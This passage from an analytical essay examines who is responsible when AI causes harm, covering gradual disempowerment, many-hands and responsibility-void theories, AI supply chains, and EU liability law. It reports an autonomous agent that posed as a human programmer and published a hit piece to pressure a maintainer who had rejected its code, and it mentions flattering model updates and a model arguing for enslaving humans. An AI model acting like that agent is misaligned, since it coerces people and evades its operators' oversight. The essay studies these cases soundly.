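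*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that sharing out the money moves the problem to the state. Citizens who live on government payments no longer fund the government, so they lose power over it while becoming more dependent on it. Economic growth could keep people from noticing this loss for a long time, and those who profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

Neither side has the stronger argument on every point. Kulveit's group give good reasons to expect most people to lose influence, but much weaker ones for expecting the owners of AI to lose it too. The forum post itself describes one way the owners could. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells them unwelcome truths, and eventually nobody is warned about problems. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed that users' approval can push a model toward flattery,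 although people noticed within days.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay by Andrew Critch, one of the two inventors of the production web, who gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result. The forum post's guess is that a scenario in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. These are estimates of different things, and both are personal judgements rather than results of a model or dataset.

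### What would count as evidence

The arguments rest mostly on scenarios, which can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is likely. The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, so a single recovery doesn't refute it. She responds to the objection that such a process is too complex to predict by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor it, but she leaves open which warning signs to look for.

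Recovery times could help test the hypothesis that these risks add up to a catastrophe. If organisations take longer and longer to recover from AI failures of similar size, their ability to repair damage is probably declining. If they recover faster each time, damage is making them better at repairs, and the hypothesis's most important assumption fails. Incident records could also show whether models from different suppliers fail on the same day or on the same kind of problem. These records would be better evidence than multiple-choice tests, which don't show whether anyone relied on the answers.

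Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and whether laws become too complex for people to understand. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. Such a fall would support their account of the economy, but their claim about politics would also require evidence that governments paid less attention to citizens as they came to depend less on citizens' taxes. If labour's share fell sharply and voters kept their influence, that would seriously weaken the argument.

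The hardest claim to test is that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It adds that depending on AI doesn't necessarily lead to this. Anthropic, for example, was still able to switch off its evaluations' internet access. A ministry or hospital could test whether its reliance on AI is reversible by taking a task back for a week. If the staff can't do the task because the people who knew how have left, the institution has lost the option of going back without anyone having decided to give it up.

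## If many contributed and nobody decided, is anyone responsible?

A hospital may become unable to work without AI because dozens of managers each let one skill lapse, perhaps each for a good reason. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome.

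The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software in 1996, with the Therac-25 among her examples. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, restate the four barriers to accountability she described. The first is many hands, and the second is bugs, which developers can dismiss as unavoidable. The third is that people can blame the computer as if it had acted on its own, and the fourth is that companies can own a program while disclaiming liability for what it does. Only the first requires many people, and a lone programmer could use any of the other three to avoid accountability.

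Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more narrowly. According to a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think it occurs when a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but no individual in it can. In an earlier article, van de Poel and colleagues described it as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility. They also distinguish five meanings of "responsibility". Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, while obligation (a duty to see that something happens) and the virtue of taking on such duties willingly and with good judgement are forward-looking.

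Responsibility can be missing in one of these senses and still be present in the others. After the furniture shop's assistant leaked an address, perhaps nobody deserved much blame, but the shop still owed its customer an explanation and possibly money, and somebody had to block access to the order table.

### Who counts as a cause?

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, start from what they call the folk ethics of responsibility. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is an agent, able to plan and to tell right from wrong, her conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and she had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing. Under the third condition, a bank teller isn't responsible for a robbery that he could have stopped only by risking his life.

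The causal condition needs a careful test when several people contribute. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever at least three of its five safeguards are weak. Each safeguard has its own team, and four of the five teams let theirs weaken. The usual test of whether someone caused a harm is whether it would have happened without their contribution. If any one of the four teams had done its job, the other three safeguards would still have been weak, so the harm would still have happened. By that test, none of the teams caused it, which can't be right.

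Braham and van Hees use a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Any three of the four weak safeguards were enough to cause the harm, but two wouldn't have been. Each of the four was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set of three, which makes it a cause even though the harm would have happened without it. The fifth team isn't a cause, because its safeguard held.

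A team's opportunity to avoid contributing depends on what it could expect when it made its choice. Suppose each of the other four teams had a 50% chance of letting its safeguard weaken. A team that neglected its own would contribute to the harm if at least two of the others did the same, which has a probability of about 69%. A team that kept its safeguard strong couldn't contribute, although the harm would still occur about 31% of the time. All four negligent teams could therefore have avoided contributing, and all four are responsible, provided they were free to keep their safeguards strong.

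This calculation assumes that the teams knew what they were part of. Suppose instead that each had been told, by a supplier it had good reason to trust, that its safeguard was a spare. Each would then have put its chance of contributing at zero. Braham and van Hees call the result an epistemic void, in which nobody is responsible because everyone acted on a false but justified belief. They had argued earlier that such voids are too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they concede that this argument isn't very convincing elsewhere. This matters for AI because most of the people who contributed to an exposed database or a drifting model never sat on a committee together. As with culpable ignorance, whether they are responsible depends largely on whether they were justified in believing that someone else had dealt with the danger.

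### A committee that ships against its own judgement

A formal vote may not settle who decided. Suppose a company will release a product only if it is secure, accurate and private, and three managers vote on each criterion. Each manager finds a fault in her own area and trusts her colleagues' judgment of theirs. Every criterion then gets two of the three votes, even though each manager thinks the product fails one of them.

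| | Secure? | Accurate? | Private? | Would she ship it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Privacy manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The product ships |

All three managers answer honestly, and every criterion passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a product that each of them would have held back. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this pattern the discursive dilemma and argued that it can leave nobody responsible.

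Braham and van Hees reply that each manager could have voted "no" on all three criteria, which would have made the release less likely. They think strategic voting is acceptable in a committee. If so, a manager who votes "yes" on two criteria has helped to release the product and could have avoided doing so.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) works out when this reply succeeds. On this account, a member is responsible for a decision unless she did as much as any vote could do to avoid it. She failed to do that if another vote would have blocked the decision in every case where hers did, and in at least one case where hers didn't. In the release committee, a manager meets this standard only by casting three no votes. A release requires at least six yes votes, and each manager can cast only three, so at least two managers must have cast a yes vote. Someone is therefore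 always responsible for a release, and in the example all three managers are.

But they also found a procedure that leaves a void even if members may vote strategically. A government asks three experts whether a farming policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs one. It adopts the policy if the majority expects no inequality and gives the same answer to both questions about the surplus. All three experts say that the policy would create no inequality but would produce a surplus the country doesn't need, so the government rejects it.

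An expert who wanted to save the policy could have denied that there would be a surplus, or said that the country needed one. But she didn't know how the others would vote. If both saw a need but disagreed about the surplus, denying the surplus would have defeated the policy. If both expected no surplus but disagreed about the need, affirming the need would have defeated it. No other vote was reliably better than the one she cast, and the same is true of her colleagues, so none of them is responsible for the rejection. Duijf and Van De Putte proved that this can't happen if a "yes" to a given question always pushes the decision in the same direction, as it does on an ordinary release checklist.

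Committees can therefore avoid voids, but strategic voting is a poor way to do it, because a company needs honest answers about security. A simpler way would be to ask the managers a fourth question, whether to ship the product at all. All three would say "no", and nobody would have to lie. The committee would then have to explain why it had blocked a product that passed every test. That could be awkward, but the committee would at least be arguing about whether the product should ship. OpenAI promised a similar separate approval step after releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

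### Voids or fragments

Even when somebody is responsible for an outcome, different people may be responsible for different features of it. Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility. They imagine a hiring committee choosing between Alice and Ben, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The votes tie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

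They proved that a procedure can avoid both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome whatever the others do. The theorem applies when there are at least three possible outcomes. It covers chains of separate decisions as well as votes, so it is relevant to an AI pipeline in which no committee meets.

The result shows only that some combination of choices will produce a void or fragmentation, not that most will. It also counts every feature of an outcome, including ones that nobody cares about, such as whether the new lecturer is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof doesn't need all of these features, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to trivial ones. They leave open which features produce it.

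On this account, fragmentation is better than a void, because a void lets culpable managers avoid responsibility. But fragmentation has drawbacks too. Someone has to judge whose part was worse, and people who want to escape blame can dispute that judgement. It can also make people responsible for things they opposed. In the US presidential election of 2000, people who voted for Ralph Nader in New Hampshire or Florida contributed to George W. Bush's victory in those states and could have made it less likely by voting for Al Gore. They therefore share responsibility, on this account, for a president most of them didn't want.

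How often voids occur depends heavily on what counts as a chance to avoid the outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold a person responsible only if she could have guaranteed that the outcome wouldn't happen. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and an innocent prisoner is executed, nobody is responsible for his death by this standard, because neither could have saved him alone. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, both are responsible, because each contributed and could have chosen not to. Their verdict is more plausible, since a governor who refused clemency can't excuse himself by pointing out that the board refused it too.

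The stricter standard is more useful for designing a procedure because it identifies who can prevent a bad result. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a dance team made up of Ann, Bob and Charles must send a woman and a man in the same colour to an opening ceremony. If they pick their costumes separately from red, white and blue, nobody can guarantee a match. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. Changing the order of decisions doesn't help the prisoner, since neither the board nor the governor can overrule the other's refusal.

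Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao had already shown how general this is. If everyone can see all the earlier choices, a procedure is free of gaps exactly when, however events unfold, there is some point at which one person can settle the outcome either way. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship, though nobody has to be in charge permanently. For the shop assistant, it would be enough to have someone who reads all three system prompts together and can refuse the combination. Nobody in the shop's supply chain sees all three together, which is a large part of why gaps appear there.

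### When nobody voted

If no individual is responsible, the organisation itself might be. Christian List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent if it has ways of forming judgements and acting on them. In the release committee example, none of the managers thought the company should ship the product, so the judgement that it should belongs to the committee, if it belongs to anyone. Pettit warned that if groups are exempt from blame, "there will be cases where no one is held responsible" for things that agents plainly did.

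In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues also treat institutions as moral agents, and note that the law already treats them as persons. They exclude AI systems from moral responsibility, arguing that such systems can't choose to act otherwise. But they see an institution's agency as ultimately reducible to that of its human members. On that view it is hard to see how a company could be to blame when none of its staff is, so corporate responsibility would fill a void only if List and Pettit's stronger view is correct.

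In practice, one can often hold a company to account without settling that dispute. Perhaps no Anthropic employee was to blame for the training errors that exposed the models' reasoning to the reward code. But the company had a process for checking training tasks, could learn that the process was failing, and had the power to stop and rebuild it. It makes sense to criticise Anthropic for that process because the company could respond by changing it.

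The furniture shop, the software firm and the AI company are harder to treat this way. They have no joint procedure for forming a judgement, and two of them may never have been in direct contact. Van de Poel and his co-authors describe a category of groups that lack a common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. Their case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands that involved farmers, agricultural organisations and a ministry. If the companies behind the shop's assistant belong in this category, they failed by not setting up a way to warn one another about updates and permissions. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral theories would agree on how to divide such duties fairly, and suppliers with different commercial interests would probably find it even harder to agree.

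In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who is about to lose her home although her landlord, her employer and the city's planners have all followed accepted rules. Young thought that looking for someone to blame was often the wrong response to such an injustice. She argues that people who take part in the processes that produce it share a forward-looking responsibility to change those processes, whether or not they did anything wrong. In her view, how much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to act with others.

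A duty shared by everybody is easy to ignore, so someone has to decide who should act first. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* examines this problem for drug residues in rivers, which manufacturers, doctors, patients and sewage plants could all do something about. It lists four standard reasons for assigning the duty to a particular actor: that actor was at fault, helped to cause the problem, belongs to the affected community, or is best able to fix it. These reasons can point to different actors. With the exposed databases, fault was hard to establish, and thousands of app builders had helped to cause the problem. Supabase was clearly the best able to fix it, because it could protect all new tables by changing one default.

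Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that if people never deserve blame for neglecting a forward-looking duty, they can put it off for ever. Once someone has a clear task and enough time to do it, failing to do it ought to count against them. By the same reasoning, Lovable, the app-building company, became easier to blame with every week that it knew about the open databases and didn't tell the affected users.

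### The responsibility gap

All of these theories are ways to find a responsible human or organisation. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there may be none. People hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows rules that its makers didn't write and may not be able to inspect. Matthias argued that if nobody could have predicted or controlled the machine's behaviour, it would be unjust to blame anybody for it, and he called this the responsibility gap.

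His argument is strongest when the behavior was a complete surprise, as when training on insecure code led a model to argue for enslaving humans. It is weaker for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill, because Anthropic had watched that skill grow from model to model. Knowing the general risk can be enough for responsibility, just as an owner who knows his dog bites is responsible even if he can't predict which visitor it will bite.

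Several critics attribute responsibility gaps to organisations rather than machines. *Diffused responsibility*, which is about AI that helps doctors make decisions, argues that these gaps result from badly managed diffusion of responsibility and aren't inherent in using AI. In its account, so many people share a task that nobody dares to take responsibility for it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise blames fragmented institutions rather than uncertainty about whether machines are agents.

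Responsible people can be hard to find even when we know they exist. Sven Nyholm has proposed looking for them among all the humans involved with a robot or an automated car. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* argues that this may be right in theory but will often fail in practice, because loose networks without a clear hierarchy develop such machines. The proposal works best inside one well-integrated organisation, where the problem was already smallest.

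Another way to close a responsibility gap is to assign responsibility instead of discovering it. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* compares this to the way institutions distribute income and opportunities. Under certain conditions, a person is responsible because an institution has fairly assigned her responsibility, even if her own acts wouldn't have made her responsible. This would guarantee that someone has to answer for what a machine does. She may not deserve blame, though, since she may have been as surprised as everyone else by what the machine did. The assignment is fair only if she has enough authority and information to do the job.

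Matthias and his critics may both be right about different cases. Better organisation would have closed the gap around the shop's order table, because somebody knew each fact that mattered. But it couldn't have helped anyone in 2024 predict how training a model on insecure code would affect its views on slavery.

### Somebody else's module

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why information rarely reaches the person who needs it. Earlier work on the problem of many hands mostly studied single organisations, but today's products often depend on services that several companies continue to run. Each company can usually see only a step or two along this chain, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. Even a home thermostat may use a weather service that relies on thermometers owned by other people.

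The contributors can also change from one use to the next. One company's service may detect a face in a video, which prompts a second company's service to identify the person and a third company's to raise an alarm. If there is no face, the second and third companies play no part. An investigator may therefore be able to identify the contributors only after the harm has occurred.

Cobbe and colleagues think that risk assessments work poorly for such chains. A good assessment requires knowing how a model was built and how people use it, and the provider and the customer each know only one of these. Requiring either of them to manage the whole risk may just produce paperwork.

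They don't think all of this is accidental. A customer may depend completely on a large provider, which depends very little on any one customer. The provider can therefore write a contract that lets it change or withdraw its service at will and disclaims responsibility for what happens when people use it. Nissenbaum saw the same combination of control and disclaimers in the software licences of the 1990s. When a company has arranged not to know about something or not to answer for it, someone chose the gap in responsibility, though perhaps it was lawyers who were thinking about lawsuits in general.

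For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 people who build AI where they thought their responsibility ended. The interviewees worked at companies, at universities and on open-source projects in North America, Europe, Asia and Africa. Nearly all acknowledged that AI could do harm, and nearly all thought that preventing it was a job for someone else in the supply chain.

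People who made general tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because others had written it, and he expected the next engineer to know about biased translations. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

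Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible, but working this way also teaches engineers to treat whatever lies outside their own part as somebody else's concern, sometimes including the people the product might hurt. The engineers described this division of labour as a plain fact and didn't seem to be making excuses.

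The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and 26 of the 27 interviewees were men. The interviews also record what engineers said about their work, not what they did. But they suggest how an epistemic void could form if everyone believes that the next person will deal with the problem. It would be a true void only if that belief was justified, and here the justification often looks weak. The translation engineer knew that translations can be biased and gave no sign of having asked whether his users would check. He could have tested a few hundred sentences or written a warning. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, he would share responsibility for a biased translation that reached the public, though not for every other fault in the finished product.

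Widder's later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (2023), suggests three ways forward. Companies could state more clearly who does which ethical task, make it easier for people along the chain to share what they know, or find ways of solving problems that don't depend on modular supply chains. The first option takes the least effort, but it works only for problems that somebody has thought to list.

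*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) objects to describing AI supply chains as if nobody planned them. People built them and can redesign them, and the impression that they were unplanned suits the companies with the most power. The title names four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it, and preventing it. Different companies can provide different responses. In the shop's case, the software firm could cut off access to the order table within a minute, long before anyone worked out who should pay.

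Reed and colleagues propose four criteria for dividing responsibility: what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The software firm bears heavy responsibility for the leak on all four, because it left the table open and was the only party that could easily have known this and changed it. The AI company contributed the model's new ability and knew about it, but couldn't see the table. The shop knew and controlled the least. Yet Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI, here the shop, primarily responsible to a regulator. One practical reason is that the customer whose address leaked knows where to find the shop and has never heard of the others. But this is fair only if the shop can then hold its suppliers responsible, which many standard contracts don't allow.

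### Blame for the nearest person

If nobody deliberately divides responsibility, it tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company that built it.

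The fatal Uber crash of 2018 partly fits this description. The car's emergency brake was switched off, and the company relied on a single safety driver to watch the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some blame. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against driver inattention, a well-known result of asking people to watch a machine that almost never fails. Blaming Vasquez did not address most of the causes of the crash.

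An article on AIhub adds that such people also do much of the work of keeping automated systems reliable, by quietly correcting errors every day, but that others credit the AI. A company that believes the AI is reliable on its own may then decide that it needs fewer people to watch it, and will learn what they were doing only after they have left.

### Can effort close every gap?

Elish's operators are at least easy to find, but the owner of an AI agent may not be. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account turned out to belong to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets agents work for long periods without supervision. The agent then wrote and published an attack on Shambaugh. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published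 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that it accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and later apologised. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes it as an agent "of unknown ownership" that was trying to shame him into accepting its code.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that some gaps can't be closed however hard people try. It starts from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public, which can pass judgement and impose consequences. The paper argues that sometimes no available actor can fill that role. It calls this constitutive unaccountability, because it follows from how the people, systems and institutions are arranged.

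From 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question. They then answered the questions for OpenClaw, using its public documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. OpenClaw had hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaimed all liability. The agent's default template read, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The agent posed as a human programmer, and the person who ran it remained unidentified for more than a week. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. They didn't detect the other three conditions: people deferring too readily to the AI, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

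Nobody can say how unusual a count of 17 is until someone applies the questions to ordinary products. Three of the conditions are that the AI isn't a legal person, isn't a natural person, and can't learn from punishment as a human would. Every current AI system meets these, so even a carefully run hospital AI system would score at least three. Nguyen and colleagues also chose what they consider the most autonomous publicly documented agent, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the count.

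Their larger claim is that effort can't succeed while the arrangement stays the same. This is true, but mostly by definition, because they count any new law, different contract or named owner that would make someone answerable as a change to the arrangement. They also place the conditions on a scale. Some are practical, and a company can remove them by giving a named person the job. Removing many others requires new rules or incentives, which the companies that benefit from the present ones will resist. The conditions at the far end are the only ones that make accountability impossible under any arrangement, because a program can't suffer a punishment or feel remorse. Even then, they note, institutions can move the burden to a human or keep such systems out of use.

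So the one gap that no effort can close is that the software itself can't be held to account. That would be a disaster only if there were no human to hold to account instead, and in this case there was an operator, who came forward. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises Shambaugh's later post, the operator described running the agent on a schedule, with models from several providers and very little supervision.

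The operator meets all three of Braham and van Hees's conditions. They could plan and tell right from wrong, they set up the agent that wrote the attack, and they could have avoided contributing by reading its posts before they went out. Under these conditions, the operator can be responsible without having decided to attack anyone, or even having imagined it. Others share responsibility for other features of the outcome. Whoever wrote OpenClaw's default template helped make the agent pass for a person, but didn't choose to let this one post to a blog unsupervised.

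However, the operator remained anonymous, so the gap only partly closed. Shambaugh got an explanation, but he still couldn't name anyone in a complaint, and no court or employer could impose consequences on the operator. More effort could close most of the remaining gap. The site that hosts the code could require every automated account to have an owner whose identity it has checked. Some operators would lie, and the rule would burden some honest programmers who have good reasons to work under a pseudonym.

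## Can the law assign liability without finding a decision?

Courts can order a company to pay for harm without settling who deserves moral blame for it. This is easier when the law only requires the victim to show that a product was unsafe than when she must show that a particular company behaved badly.

Suppose the furniture shop in Denmark also sells a motorised desk under its own brand, which customers raise and lower by talking to the assistant. One night the AI company replaces the model with a newer one under the same name. The next day the new model misinterprets a customer's command and lowers the desk onto her hand. She is a pianist, and the injury costs her €1 million in earnings.

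### What the pianist would have to prove in negligence

Negligence is the usual basis for claims over accidental harm. The claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused her loss. She doesn't have to identify a decision, so the software firm that left the order table open could be negligent.

But the pianist does need to find conduct to criticise. The shop changed nothing. The software firm tested the desk carefully before it went on sale, and the AI company made its model better at most things and had never heard of the desk. Each can argue, perhaps truthfully, that it behaved reasonably. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst,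 who thinks many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works.

She also has to prove who caused the injury. Suppose we know that exactly one of the three companies made a careless mistake. The evidence gives a 40% chance that it was the AI company, 35% that it was the software firm and 25% that it was the shop. If the court requires each claim to be more likely true than not, she loses all three. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes from Cobbe and colleagues' work that it may be impossible to identify even which combination of companies caused a given output.

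Negligence claims are much easier to make when records show that somebody chose to take a risk. A claimant who could prove that a company released an update despite its own testers' doubts would at least know whom to sue and for what.

### Software as a product

Since 1985 the EU has applied strict liability to defective products, meaning that producers must pay for the harm these products cause even without proof of fault. It was long unclear whether those rules covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product, including AI and programs that run on a supplier's servers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover a product only if it reaches the market or enters service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

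The pianist would have to prove that the desk was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, and a warning in the manual doesn't make an unsafe desk safe. The shop counts as a manufacturer because it put its own brand on the desk. The software firm and the AI company can be liable as makers of components if their parts made the desk defective. If the AI company is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. No contract can take away these rights.

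The Directive's preamble adds that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. In law, this closes much of the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described, because the company pays even if it couldn't have predicted the behaviour.

Courts must still decide what counts as "defective", though, which brings back some of the old difficulties. A desk that misunderstands one command in a thousand is probably less safe than the public may expect, but the answer is less clear for one that misunderstands one in ten million. No court has yet ruled on what failure rate makes a product defective under the new rules. Courts will also have to decide how to treat bad advice. The Directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. If a chatbot tells a customer to mix two dangerous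 cleaning fluids, the chatbot is software, but the harm comes from the information it gives her.

### Updates and modified models

Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. Control includes agreeing to let somebody else supply the updates. The shop sold a desk that worked, and the AI company later replaced the model. If the shop had agreed to that arrangement, it is liable to the victim for harm caused by this dependency drift, even though it changed nothing itself and did not notice the replacement.

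A manufacturer can also be liable for harm if it could have supplied an update that the product needed to stay safe and didn't, although the Directive doesn't require companies to issue updates. If the pianist had ignored a safety update, a court could reduce her compensation.

Someone who substantially modifies another company's product, outside that company's control, and then puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Fine-tuning a general chatbot to control machinery could easily qualify. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the harm relates to a part of the product the modification didn't affect. Proving this may be practical for a desk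 with a new motor, but it is much harder for a fine-tuned model, because nobody can easily separate the effects of the base model from those of the later training.

One defence matters especially for emergent capabilities. A company isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while it controlled the product, didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company itself knew. Before 2025, a firm might have had this defence if it fine-tuned a model on insecure code and the model then gave dangerous advice on other subjects. Betley and colleagues have since published an experiment showing this effect, so the defence would probably fail now, even for a firm that has never heard of the experiment. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product, but where they keep it,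 victims will bear the losses from the first truly new failures.

### Presumptions of defect

The pianist can't inspect the model, and she may never find out which version was running that morning. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that a company's product was defective if the company fails to comply, or if she shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.

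If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or why that makes her case hard to prove. The companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

This gives companies a reason to keep good records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, argues that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. Under the Directive, a company that can produce its test results can use them to try to rebut a presumption. But records may also prove the victim's case, so a company that expects bad results could still prefer not to run the test.

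### When the supplier is bankrupt

Suppose the court traces 50% of the pianist's loss to the AI company that supplied the model, 30% to the software firm that integrated it, and 20% to the shop that deployed it. The AI company is bankrupt and can't pay anything. If each company owes only its own share, the pianist gets €300,000 from the software firm and €200,000 from the shop, and bears the other €500,000 herself.

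The Directive instead allows joint and several liability, under which the victim may claim the whole loss from any liable party. She could collect €1 million from the shop, which could then try to recover part of it from the software firm under national law. The table assumes that the shop and the firm split the missing half in the same 3 to 2 ratio as their own shares.

| | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
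|---|---|---|
| AI company (insolvent) | €0 | €0 |
| Software firm | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Shop | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Pianist receives | €500,000 | €1,000,000 |

The shop pays twice its share, and would pay five times as much as its share if the software firm also went bankrupt. That is hard on the shop, but someone has to cover a bankrupt supplier's share. The shop could have asked whether its suppliers were insured, whereas the pianist didn't know the suppliers existed.

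### Losses the Directive doesn't cover

The Directive compensates only individuals for their losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Rules like these would cover the patients the Therac-25 injured, and might cover someone whose mental illness a flattering chatbot made worse. But a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself for a claim.

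That leaves out much of what has gone wrong so far. The customer whose address leaked and the people whose data was in Lovable's open databases would have to rely on data protection law. If the assistant paid refunds the shop didn't owe, the shop would need a claim under its contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on the Directive and AI agents, distinguishes harm to people, for which a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable, from money that the agent loses.

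The rules may also take effect late. A directive normally can't bind private companies until a member state has turned it into national law, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to do so. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's bill was still not before parliament on 4 December, three weeks after public consultation closed. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

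### Duties along the chain in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties to companies before any harm occurs. Most of these duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Providers must also have written agreements with component suppliers, although most suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt.

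These rules suit a chain in which nobody sees the whole, because they require the people who know the model to inform those who know how it's used. But the furniture shop's refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 25 wouldn't have made anyone compare the three system prompts. The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, victims can't use a breach of these duties to obtain a presumption of defect.

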